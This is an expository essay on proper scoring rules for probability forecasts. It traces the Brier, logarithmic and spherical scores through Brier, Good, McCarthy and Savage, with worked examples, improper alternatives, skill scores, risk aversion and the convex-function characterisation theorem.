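# Proper scoring rules: origins and theory of the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

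## What is a proper scoring rule, and what problem did Brier want to solve?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, the formula calculates a score from that probability and whether it rains. The rule is *proper* if forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating probabilities other than the ones they believe. Many sensible-looking formulas lack this property. The three best-known proper rules are the Brier score (also called the quadratic score), the logarithmic score and the spherical score.

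Proper scoring rules began in meteorology. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace their spread to economics, where researchers use them to elicit people's beliefs, and to statistics, where fitting a model often means optimising such a score. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgement Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

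### Playing the system

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau. His three-page paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), starts from a dispute, by then more than half a century old, over verification, the meteorologists' word for checking forecasts against the weather that followed. Verification requires a scale for rating forecasts, and the forecasts that score best may not be the most useful ones. A forecaster who notices this can ignore the scale or choose forecasts that will score well. Brier called the second course "hedging" or "playing the system", and he saw that it tempts people because working out how different forecasts would affect the score is often easier than working out the weather.

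In everyday speech, to hedge is to cover both sides of a bet. Meteorologists use the word more broadly, for any difference between what forecasters believe and what they state, whether they express too much confidence or too little. In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe compares two maxims that the meteorologists Murphy and Epstein published in 1967. The first is that forecasters should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The second is that forecasters who are evaluated by a particular scoring system can and should be expected to hedge to get the best possible score. Jolliffe finds both plausible. They are compatible only if the scoring system gives forecasters nothing to gain by hedging.

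Brier wanted a verification scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He doubted that one existed for forecasts in general, but thought one did for forecasts stated as probabilities. Such forecasts were unusual in 1950, though the Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, had issued numerical rain probabilities for the Pecos Valley as early as 1920. Forecasts in words conveyed uncertainty poorly. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a Weather Bureau note from Philadelphia in the 1960s, Stallard complains that some forecasters wrote "chance" when they meant 50 per cent and others when they meant less than 20, and that many flatly forecast rain or no rain, without the skill to back it, just to avoid criticism.

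### The definitions

The *report*, p, is the probability that the forecaster states, and the *belief*, q, is the probability that the forecaster actually holds. With two outcomes, each is a single number, such as the probability of rain. With more outcomes, each is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The score for a report p when outcome i happens is written S(p, i).

Before the event nobody knows which score will come up, so the forecaster has to go by the *expected score*: the average of the possible scores, each weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. For rain, that is

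q × S(p, rain) + (1 − q) × S(p, dry).

The rule is proper if, for every belief q, the report p = q gives an expected score at least as high as any other report does. It is *strictly proper* if p = q does better than every other report. The words "for every belief" matter here, because a rule that brings out honesty only from people who believe 50 per cent is of little use. (This general condition came after Brier; Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy, in 1956, with the first clear statement.)

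Authors disagree about the sign of the score, but the choice makes no substantive difference. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, which forecasters try to maximize. Waghmare and Ziegel treat it as a penalty and report that most recent work does the same. In the definitions above, S is a reward, but Brier's own score is a penalty.

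### Brier's score and his ten rain forecasts

Suppose a forecaster makes n forecasts, each of which spreads probability over the same r classes of weather. Let fᵢⱼ be the probability given to class j on occasion i, and let Eᵢⱼ be 1 if class j happened on that occasion and 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)².

The score is the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened, summed over the classes and averaged over the occasions. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 also gives no rain a probability of 0.3. The penalty is then 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, for being certain and wrong every time, because each forecast then misses by 1 in two classes.

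With only two classes, the same error appears twice in the sum, and many authors prefer to count it once. They write the penalty for a single event as (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This penalty runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of Brier's P. The Philadelphia forecasters scored themselves this way between 1963 and 1965, and the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* teaches this version. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, also halves the score for football matches with three possible results, purely by convention. Halving does not change who does best, but readers need to know which version the author used to interpret a published "Brier score of 0.2", because the two versions differ by a factor of two.

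Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored P = 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. To judge the 0.19, he compared it with what a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have scored by giving the same probability of rain each time. A constant forecast of 0.3 gets a penalty of 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 on each of the three wet occasions and 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 on each of the seven dry ones, for an average of 0.42. A constant forecast of 0.2 averages 0.44.

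Brier chose 0.2 as an example of a climatological probability, meaning the long-run frequency of rain for the place and season. The difference between 0.44 and 0.42 is therefore the credit a forecaster earns for sensing that the period would be wetter than normal, without knowing which days would be wet. A forecaster who said "no rain" with certainty every time, because dry weather is more common, would have scored 0.60. Ten forecasts are far too few to establish anyone's skill, and Brier used them only to show the arithmetic.

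Brier also took a longer run of 85 forecasts, grouped them by stated probability, and compared each group with how often it had rained. He saw some relationship between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, but thought the forecaster should adjust the scale. Agreement between the two is called *calibration*. He added that good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the climatological probability every day will be well calibrated in the long run, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. To lower P, a forecaster has to bring stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies and give more forecasts near 0 or 1.

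A section of the Weather Bureau had been trying out the score on six-hour rain forecasts for several months before the paper came out. The score met some criticism at first, and Brier attributed most of it to misunderstanding or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

### What Brier showed, and what he only asserted

Brier's paper contains two claims about the best forecast under P, and they are easy to run together.

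One concerns constant forecasts. If it rained on a fraction o of the occasions and the forecaster always said f, the average penalty is 2o(1 − f)² + 2(1 − o)f², which rearranges to

2(f − o)² + 2o(1 − o).

Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = o, so the best constant forecast is the observed frequency. With o = 0.3, the second term is 0.42, and always forecasting 0.2 adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, which matches Brier's figures. Brier called the result "easy to show", omitted the algebra, and gave the minimum score for any number of classes as 1 minus the sum of the squared frequencies.

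That is a fact about frequencies, which nobody knows until afterwards. Brier also claimed that P encourages forecasters, who have to speak beforehand, to state unbiased estimates of each probability, and this is the claim that bears on hedging. He offered no general proof of it. He appealed to experience, and predicted that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would soon learn that "he is fooling nobody but himself". Waghmare and Ziegel write that Brier "showed" that his score gives forecasters a reason to state their most accurate estimate. The claim is true, but "showed" seems a little generous to the 1950 paper.

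The missing proof is short. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability q and reports p. With probability q it rains and the penalty is 2(1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it stays dry and the penalty is 2p². The expected penalty is

2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p²
= 2(q − 2pq + p²)
= 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q).

The algebra is the same as for the constant forecast, with the forecaster's belief q in place of the observed frequency. The term 2q(1 − q) comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report p. The term 2(p − q)² is the expected penalty added by misreporting. It is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so the score is strictly proper. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, 0.44 for reporting 0.8, and 0.60 for reporting 1.

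The argument also holds for more than two classes and for a long run of forecasts. With more than two classes, the expected penalty is the sum of (pⱼ − qⱼ)² over the classes plus a term that does not depend on the report. Over a long run, P is an average over occasions, so a forecaster who reports honestly on each occasion also expects the lowest P.

The proof does not assume that rain has a "true" probability. Bröcker and Smith (2006) emphasize this in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, and use it to explain why scores should be proper even for forecasts from computer models, which have no incentive to hedge. They argue that an improper score is internally inconsistent. Even if the weather were drawn at random from the distribution that one forecast describes, a different forecast could have a better expected score. This makes an improper score a poor tool for comparing models.

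Some meteorologists also wanted scores to be *equitable*, meaning that forecasters who are equally unable to tell one day from the next should expect the same score. For example, someone who always says 0.3 should expect the same score as someone who always says 0.2. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no score that averages separate marks for separate forecasts, as Brier's does, can be both proper and equitable. For strictly proper scores, this is because only the honest forecast has the best expected score, so a person who believes the probability is 0.3 must expect to do worse by saying 0.2.

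### Plausible rules that fail

Squaring the errors matters because a simpler rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The *linear score* is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it does not. This rule is improper. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting it, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain.

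For any belief q, the expected linear score is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which is a straight line in the report p. The line slopes up if the forecaster thinks rain more likely than not, so the best report is 1, and it slopes down if they think rain less likely, which makes the best report 0. At q = 0.5 the line is flat and every report has the same expected score. An agency that paid forecasters by the linear score would therefore get the yes-or-no forecasts that probabilities were supposed to replace.

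Another simple rule is the *zero-one score*, which gives 1 if the outcome that the forecaster rated most probable happens and 0 if it does not, with the point split when there is a tie. Its average over many forecasts is the success rate. The rule is proper, because forecasters can't improve their expected score by favoring an outcome they think less likely, but it is not strictly proper. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 whether they report 0.7, 0.51 or 1. A careful forecaster and a reckless one who favor the same outcomes therefore get the same score.

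Here is what a forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect from four different reports:

| Reported chance of rain | Brier's P (lower is better) | Linear score (higher is better) | Zero-one score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear score becomes proper if we double the reward and subtract the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. This penalty is largest when a forecaster puts all the probability on one outcome, and it is just large enough to cancel the gain from exaggerating. Bröcker and Smith call the continuous version of this score the "proper linear score". For a finite list of outcomes, subtracting a further 1 gives Gneiting and Raftery's formula for the Brier score, written as a reward.

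Mistakes like the linear score also occur in published research. Gneiting and Raftery point to a score that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed for weather forecasts in 1999, nearly fifty years after Brier's paper. It rewards forecasters for the probability they placed close to the observed value. It resembles the linear score and is also improper.

### Skill scores and bonuses

A proper score can also lose its propriety after the fact, when somebody rescales it. The usual motive is fairness between places. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, always stating the long-run frequency of rain costs an average of 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster in the dry place will look better for no good reason. Meteorologists therefore compute a *skill score*,

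skill = 1 − B/B_ref,

where B is the forecaster's average Brier score and B_ref is the score of some reference forecast, usually climatology. Perfect forecasts get 1, forecasts no better than the reference get 0, and worse ones go negative. Stallard's group in Philadelphia used this measure under the name "percent reduction over climatology". (Confusingly, they gave the name "skill score" to the raw Brier score.) On 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, they scored 0.09, which was 41 per cent better than saying 22.5 per cent every time.

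But B_ref usually depends on the weather too. Suppose that, for a single forecast, climatology gives a 20 per cent chance of rain and the forecaster believes 50 per cent. The reference forecast's penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 if it rains and 0.2² = 0.04 if it stays dry. Dividing by these numbers makes the forecaster's own squared error count sixteen times as heavily on a dry day as on a wet one, which gives forecasters a reason to report a lower chance of rain than they believe. The best report is about 6 per cent, with an expected skill of 0.26, compared with −2.32 for the honest 50 per cent.

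Murphy studied this problem in 1973 and distinguished skill scores calculated for each forecast from those calculated for a whole collection. Both kinds are improper. Scores for individual forecasts may encourage considerable hedging, while scores for a collection generally encourage only a little. That incentive shrinks as the collection grows, and at around 100 forecasts the score is approximately strictly proper. This happens because one day's weather hardly changes the reference score in a large collection, and dividing by a nearly constant number barely changes the best report. By that standard, the Philadelphia forecasters had a negligible incentive to hedge, though someone graded on a dozen forecasts might have a larger one.

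Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score stays proper when B_ref is a fixed number calculated from other data, but not when the analyst takes the frequency of rain from the sample being assessed, as is common in practice. Mason claimed in 2004 that the Brier skill score was proper even then, but Jolliffe and Stephenson say he was wrong, as do Gneiting and Raftery. The score also stays proper if the reference gives every outcome the same probability, as MacKay's treatment implies, because the reference's penalty is then the same whatever happens. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* adds objections unrelated to hedging, including that the skill-score form of the Brier score is biased and that a "perfect" score of 1 is often out of reach because forecasters can't control uncertainty about starting conditions.

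MacKay notes that when forecasters are paid, rewards that rise linearly with a proper score keep it proper, but other transformations generally do not. The natural mistake is to pay a bonus for beating a threshold. Suppose an employer pays a bonus whenever the penalty on a forecast, on the 0-to-1 scale, is under 0.05. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so will be penalised 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, and so will never get the bonus. If the same forecaster says 0.8 instead, the penalty when it rains is 0.04, which earns the bonus every time.

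## How did paying experts for honest probabilities lead to a general theory?

Brier wanted to grade forecasters without tempting them to hedge. A client who hires an expert has much the same problem, except that the score now determines the expert's fee. If the fee rewards exaggeration, the client pays for exaggerated advice. Treating the score as a fee also raised the question of how to get the expert to put any work into the forecast, which Brier had not addressed.

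### Good's logarithmic fee

The British mathematician I. J. Good spoke about decision-making at a Royal Statistical Society conference in Cambridge on 22 September 1951. In the published lecture, *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), he suggested a way to encourage consultants to estimate probabilities accurately and mentioned a connection with information theory.

Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes for economics students, gives Good's rule as

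S(p, i) = ln pᵢ,

the natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a client who wants anyone to take the job has to add a fixed sum. With two outcomes, adding ln 2 makes the fee zero for a report of 50 per cent. At £100 a unit, an expert who reports a 70 per cent chance of rain then earns £34 if it rains and owes £51 if it does not.

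The proof that this rule is strictly proper takes one line. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. The expected gain from reporting p instead of the belief q is therefore

Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 0,

with equality only when p = q. (The sums assume that the expert gives every outcome some chance, but the result holds without that.) Before the fixed sum, someone who believes 0.7 expects −0.61 for saying so and −0.76 for saying 0.9. Claiming certainty has an expected score of minus infinity.

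Many other rules also reward honesty, so propriety alone does not explain the choice of the logarithm. One advantage of logarithmic fees, which Brier's score lacks, is that the fees for successive forecasts add up to the fee for a single joint forecast. Suppose an expert gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and, if Saturday is wet, a 50 per cent chance of rain on Sunday. The chance of two wet days is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.3. The client therefore pays the same for one forecast of the whole weekend as for two forecasts in sequence, and the expert gains nothing by splitting the work.

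The logarithm also links scoring to information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon proposed that learning of an event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin toss conveys one bit. An expert's logarithmic score is therefore, up to a choice of units, the negative of the information the outcome conveys to someone who holds the reported probabilities. An honest expert who gives an event a probability of 0.7 expects the outcome to convey 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who considers both outcomes equally likely. The difference, 0.12 bits, is what the expert expects to earn under the version of the fee that pays nothing for a report of 50 per cent.

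### Selling the forecaster the business

Good's fee does not depend on what the client will do with the forecast. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed Lisp, started from the client's decision in *Measures of the Value of Information* (1956), a two-page paper that Shannon had put into the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. When the economist Martin Shubik later asked about the paper, McCarthy (1981) replied by letter that there was "less than meets the eye". The letter is still a clear account of the idea.

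McCarthy considered a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client's own earnings depend on the weather and on the action the client takes. The weatherman can run experiments to improve the forecast, at some cost to himself. McCarthy wanted a payment rule that would make the weatherman report his real probabilities and run exactly the experiments the client would run if the client faced the same costs.

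For the reporting half, it is enough to pay the weatherman whatever the client earns by acting on the forecast. Let w(a, i) be the client's earnings from action a in weather i, and let a(p) be the action with the best expected earnings if the report p is right. The payment is

S(p, i) = w(a(p), i).

A weatherman who believes q and reports p expects to be paid Σ qᵢ w(a(p), i), which is what the client would expect to earn from action a(p) if the client also believed q. Action a(q) maximizes this expectation, so the weatherman does best by reporting q, which leads the client to choose a(q).

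A market stallholder makes £100 by opening on a dry day, loses £60 by opening on a wet one, and makes nothing by staying at home, so opening is worthwhile if the chance of rain is below 62.5 per cent. Suppose a weatherman receives the stallholder's profit or bears the loss. If he believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent and says so, the stall stays shut and he gets nothing. If he says 50 per cent, the stall opens and he expects to lose £12. But if he says 90 per cent, the stall still stays shut and he does no worse than by being honest, so this payment rule is proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one score works the same way, with a client who wins a point by naming the right outcome. A rule of this kind is strictly proper only if the client's best action changes whenever the probability does, as it might for someone deciding how much stock to order.

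Now suppose the weatherman starts at 50 per cent and can pay £10 to send up a balloon that will show whether the day will be dry. Without the balloon, the stallholder opens and expects to make £20. With it, the stallholder opens only if the day will be dry, which raises the expected takings to £50. The balloon is worth £30 to the stallholder, and a weatherman who receives all the takings will send it up. A weatherman who receives a tenth of the takings has just as much reason to be honest, but he won't send up the balloon because it is worth only £3 to him.

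In the theory of honest reporting, the size of the payment doesn't matter. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome, because neither change affects which report is best. The multiple does affect how much effort is worth putting into the report, though.

McCarthy proposed that the stallholder sell the weatherman the business, at a price they negotiate, and add a fair side bet on the weather, using the probabilities that held before any experiment. For example, the weatherman might pay the stallholder £80 if it is dry and collect £80 if it is wet. If dry and wet weather are equally likely, this bet is worth nothing on average, with or without the balloon, because the balloon does not change the weather. But the bet can move risk from one party to the other. With this bet, a weatherman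 who simply opens the stall makes £20 in either weather, before subtracting the price of the business.

McCarthy conjectured more generally that when a result depends entirely on one contractor, only selling the contractor the business gives a full incentive. However, the contractor may be unable to afford it. McCarthy also expected that when a result depends on several people's efforts, generally no contract would let them earn as much as they could by acting as one person. He thought society might often work better than such a theory predicts because people like to do what others expect of them; for example, a contractor about to retire doesn't usually botch the last job.

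The 1956 paper also contained a theorem describing every strictly proper rule. Border notes that McCarthy stated it without proof and credits Hendrickson and Buehler with a full proof, published in 1971. The mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error in McCarthy's paper that affected the case of just two possible weather outcomes, such as rain or no rain. McCarthy admitted in the letter that by then he had lost interest and "never understood exactly what was at issue".

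### A rule from psychology

The spherical score, the last of the three well-known rules to appear, came from outside both meteorology and economics. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to work in psychology by Roby in 1964. Its formula is

S(p, i) = pᵢ / √(Σⱼ pⱼ²).

The numerator is the linear score, which on its own rewards forecasters for claiming certainty. The denominator is the Euclidean length of the vector of probabilities, which grows as the forecaster concentrates probability on one outcome. For someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.76 and claiming certainty gives 0.70, so exaggerating lowers the expected score.

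Good returned to the subject in 1971 and generalised Roby's rule to a family, now usually called pseudospherical. It replaces the squares with another power α greater than 1:

S(p, i) = pᵢ^(α−1) / (Σⱼ pⱼ^α)^((α−1)/α).

Setting α = 2 gives the spherical score back.

### Savage and the measurement of opinion

By 1971 many proper rules were known, and the statistician Leonard Savage was asking what they measured. He held that a probability is a person's opinion and that there is no "true probability" for it to match. This makes it hard to say what it means for someone's probability of rain to be 0.7. Strictly proper scoring rules offer a definition based on behavior, in which 0.7 is the number the person would choose to report if such a rule determined their pay.

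Savage's paper, *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*, came out in December 1971, a month after his sudden death. Nine of its ten sections are mathematical. Sono (2006) quotes the tenth, "Practical sidelights", at length in a Japanese commentary on it, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Savage admitted he had done no practical work in the area, but his list of difficulties remains sound.

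The worst of them arises when an expert's advice can prevent the event that would test it. Suppose an oil company wants a geologist's opinion of a well. If the company is going to drill anyway, it can offer the geologist shares in the well at various prices and see which offers the geologist takes. But if the decision depends on the geologist's opinion, a pessimistic report stops the drilling, and nobody finds out how good the report was. Savage saw the same problem when surgeons decide against operations and colleges reject students. He thought giving the expert a share of the business might solve it, which is close to McCarthy's idea. This works in the stallholder's case because staying at home has a known payoff, so the weatherman's pay is settled even when the stall stays closed.

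Savage also saw that a client can use an expert's probabilities without believing them. An expert who always gave a tiny probability to what actually happened, and to nothing else, would be as useful as an omniscient one, though it would be foolish to adopt that expert's opinions. More realistically, a client may learn that an expert tends to be optimistic and lower the forecasts to compensate. If the expert suspects this, Savage warned, they "may well be on the escalator to perdition", with each correcting for the other's corrections. A scoring rule gives the expert no reason to start adjusting the forecasts, provided the fee depends on the report as given.

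Savage suggested a crude rule for choosing among experts: pick the one whose past opinions, applied to your affairs, would have brought you the largest average income. This rule applies McCarthy's payment scheme to experts' track records. Savage thought it silly where there was little experience to go on, and never fully objective. For example, someone looking for water may have to choose between a diviner whom the whole neighborhood trusts and a geology professor who has never located a well.

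Savage also hoped that scoring rules would have uses beyond paying experts. Schools could ask students for probabilities on the options in a multiple-choice test. People could also practice on themselves, because it is hard to work out one's own probabilities. Those who had tried it generally felt that regular scoring made them less vague, though Savage conceded that this would be difficult to test, or even to state precisely.

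### De Finetti's sure loss

Savage had been discussing these questions for at least ten years with Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who also held that probabilities are opinions. De Finetti used squared error to argue that opinions should obey the laws of probability.

Suppose someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The penalty is then 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving each a probability of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The first pair of probabilities is therefore worse whatever happens, and we can tell this without knowing the chance of rain.

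The same holds for any pair that doesn't add up to 1. If the two numbers add up to 1 + s, subtracting s/2 from each lowers the penalty by s²/2 in either weather. Here s is 0.2, so the penalty falls by 0.02. If a pair adds up to 1, no other pair has a lower penalty in both cases, because such a pair would also have a lower expected penalty, and the original pair already has the lowest expected penalty for somebody who believes it.

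The philosopher John Norton objects that the result depends on the choice of scoring rule, and it does. If the penalty is the absolute error, probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain have a total penalty of 1.00 in either weather. So do 0.5 and 0.5, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. If the penalty is the square root of the absolute error, the argument favors the incoherent pair, 0.6 and 0.6, whose total penalty is 1.407 in either weather, compared with 1.414 for 0.5 and 0.5.

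The usual reply is that the argument does not depend on squared error. Every continuous, strictly proper rule penalizes incoherent opinions in the same way. With logarithmic penalties, for example, the two pairs receive penalties of 1.43 and 1.39. The argument fails for improper rules, but nobody should use those to judge opinions anyway.

But propriety is defined by *expected* scores, and calculating an expected score already requires weighting outcomes by probabilities. Someone who doubts that opinions should be probabilities has no obvious reason to accept that test. Norton complains more broadly that any such proof needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion. He seems right about this proof, at least as an attempt to convert a determined skeptic. The objection matters much less for elicitation, because an expert whose fee already depends on a strictly proper rule loses money by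 being incoherent.

### Experts who dislike risk

All of this assumes that experts are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. Border explicitly states that a proper rule gives the right incentive to a risk-neutral forecaster. Most people are not risk-neutral about sums that matter to them, and this is the most serious objection to using proper rules to pay experts.

Suppose an expert receives 1 − (1 − p)² if an event happens and 1 − p² if it does not, which is the Brier score turned into a reward. The expert believes 0.8. An honest report pays 0.96 or 0.36, for an average of 0.84. Now let the expert value money by its square root, so that each extra pound is worth less than the one before, and suppose this fee is all the money the expert has. The best report is then the p that maximises

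0.8 √(1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.2 √(1 − p²),

and that is about 0.74. It pays 0.93 or 0.46. The expert has given up less than half a per cent of the average fee to make the gap between the good and bad results about a fifth smaller. Misreporting is such cheap insurance because the expected loss from it is the *square* of the misstatement, which is tiny when the misstatement is small.

Savage noted that large stakes make experts think hard but also make them shade their answers. He hoped clients could instead use small or even purely symbolic payments on top of an ordinary fee. Smaller payments do reduce the shading: if the same expert has other wealth worth ten times the maximum payment, the best report is about 0.796, which is practically honest. This calculation doesn't show whether small payments would also make experts think harder.

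Scoring rules give experts almost no incentive to be accurate about very rare events. Suppose an expert believes a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance but reports two in a million. Under the Brier reward, the expected loss is a million-millionth of the stake, or a ten-thousandth of a penny on a stake of £1 million. Savage thought that any serious cash incentive here would run into insuperable difficulties because of people's attitudes to large sums. Pooling cases helps only to a limited extent. Savage could guess that the next million American births would include about two sets of quadruplets, but an expert would want to know that a particular mother was young and herself a twin, and there are not a million cases like hers to count.

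A client who knows how the expert values money can choose payments whose *value* to the expert equals the score. For the square-root expert, the client pays the square of the reward, which is 0.92 or 0.13 for a report of 0.8, and honesty is best again. Alternatively, the client can leave the payments alone and work backwards from the reported 0.74 to the belief of 0.8. Knowing the expert's attitude to money is necessary for both methods but may not be enough, because people also tend to treat probabilities unevenly when they make choices, for instance by giving long shots more weight than they deserve. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that a rule fitted to such a person's valuation of money elicits these distorted weights instead of the belief itself. The paper suggests a procedure for recovering the belief, but the client must also know the distortion to use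 it.

The other remedy is to use the expert's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of winning a fixed prize. An expert who believes 0.8 and says so gets a 96 per cent chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36 per cent chance if it does not, or 84 per cent overall. Because the only possible results are prize or no prize, anyone who prefers the prize wants the highest overall chance of it, however they feel about risk. The client need not know how the expert values money, which makes this the more attractive remedy in theory. But experts must correctly combine the chance of the event with the chances of winning, and people who overweight small probabilities will not do that. The score must also have a minimum and a maximum. Good's logarithmic score has no minimum, so a client using it this way would have to bar reports too close to zero.

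### Who was first?

Accounts differ on who originated proper scoring rules. In 1971, Savage named Brier's paper as the earliest known reference to them. Border reports that people generally credit Brier with showing that strictly proper rules exist, but he finds Brier's argument hard to follow and says that Good proved the logarithmic rule strictly proper in 1951. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea to both Brier and Good. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not game, and McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in its modern sense.

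The disagreement over credit is largely about what counts as the idea. Brier wanted to encourage honest probabilities and had a rule that did so, but he had no general proof. Good's claim rests on a proof for a single rule, and McCarthy gave the general condition. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, published after the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores were all in print.

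## Which scoring rules are proper?

A theorem that McCarthy announced in 1956 shows that the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores are three cases of one construction. Every proper rule comes from a convex function. A convex function has a bowl-shaped graph, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The function is *strictly* convex if its graph has no straight stretches.

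### A bowl and the lines that touch it

With two outcomes, the whole theorem can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief q, the probability of rain, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected score. Brier's P is taken with a minus sign, so that it is a reward. A report of 0.7 then scores −0.18 if it rains and −0.98 if it stays dry. Its expected score is a straight line that rises from −0.98 at q = 0 to −0.18 at q = 1. Each report has its own line, whose heights at the two edges of the graph are the report's two possible scores. Forecasters want the report whose line is highest at their own belief.

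The curve G(q) shows the expected score of a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports it honestly. For Brier's score, G(q) = −2q(1 − q), which is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 and falls to −0.5 at q = 0.5. The straight line showing the expected score of reporting 0.7 touches this curve at q = 0.7, where both equal −0.42, and lies below it everywhere else. The line for reporting 0.9 touches the curve at q = 0.9 and equals −0.50 at q = 0.7. Someone who believes 0.7 therefore expects to score 0.08 lower by reporting 0.9 than by reporting 0.7.

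Any other bowl would work too, because a line that touches a bowl never rises above it. If G'(p) is the slope of the line that touches G at p, the heights of that line at the edges are

S(p, rain) = G(p) + (1 − p)G'(p)
S(p, dry) = G(p) − pG'(p).

For the improper linear score, by contrast, the line for a report p runs from 1 − p on the left to p on the right, so all the lines cross at q = 0.5. To the right of that point, the line for certain rain is the highest, so forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating.

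For the zero-one score, G is V-shaped, with its corner at q = 0.5. All reports above 0.5 share the same touching line, which runs along the right arm of the V, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. At the corner, a touching line can have any slope from −1 to 1, and awarding half a point for a tie amounts to choosing the flat line. Mathematicians call the slope of any touching line a *subgradient*. Where the curve is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary derivative.

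### The theorem and its proof

With m outcomes, p and q are lists of m probabilities, the touching line becomes a flat surface, and the subgradient G'(p) is a list of m slopes. Write G'(p)·p for the sum of G'ⱼ(p)pⱼ over the outcomes. A rule is *regular* if its scores are all finite, except that it may give −∞ when an outcome happens that the forecaster called impossible. Gneiting and Raftery state the theorem, which they name after McCarthy and Savage, as follows. A regular rule is proper exactly when

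S(p, i) = G(p) − G'(p)·p + G'ᵢ(p)

for some convex function G with subgradient G'(p) at each p. It is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex.

Suppose first that S has this form. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects

Σ qᵢ S(p, i) = G(p) + G'(p)·(q − p) ≤ G(q).

The inequality holds because the touching surface never rises above G. An honest report has an expected score of exactly G(q), so no other report does better. If G is strictly convex, every other report does worse. A flat surface that met G at both p and q would have to pass above G halfway between them, because G lies below the straight line joining those two points.

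For the other direction, suppose S is proper and let G(q) = Σ qᵢ S(q, i), the honest forecaster's expected score. For a fixed report p, the expected score Σ qᵢ S(p, i) is a flat surface over the possible beliefs q. Propriety means that G(q) is the height of the highest of these surfaces at each q, and the highest of a family of flat surfaces is always convex. Also,

G(q) ≥ Σ qᵢ S(p, i) = G(p) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) S(p, i),

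so the scores S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) are themselves a subgradient of G at p. If we use them as G'(p) in the formula, G'(p)·p equals G(p), the first two terms cancel, and S(p, i) is left. If S is strictly proper, G can't have a straight stretch. The surface for a report in the middle of the stretch would touch G all the way along it, and that report would do as well as honesty for people with other beliefs.

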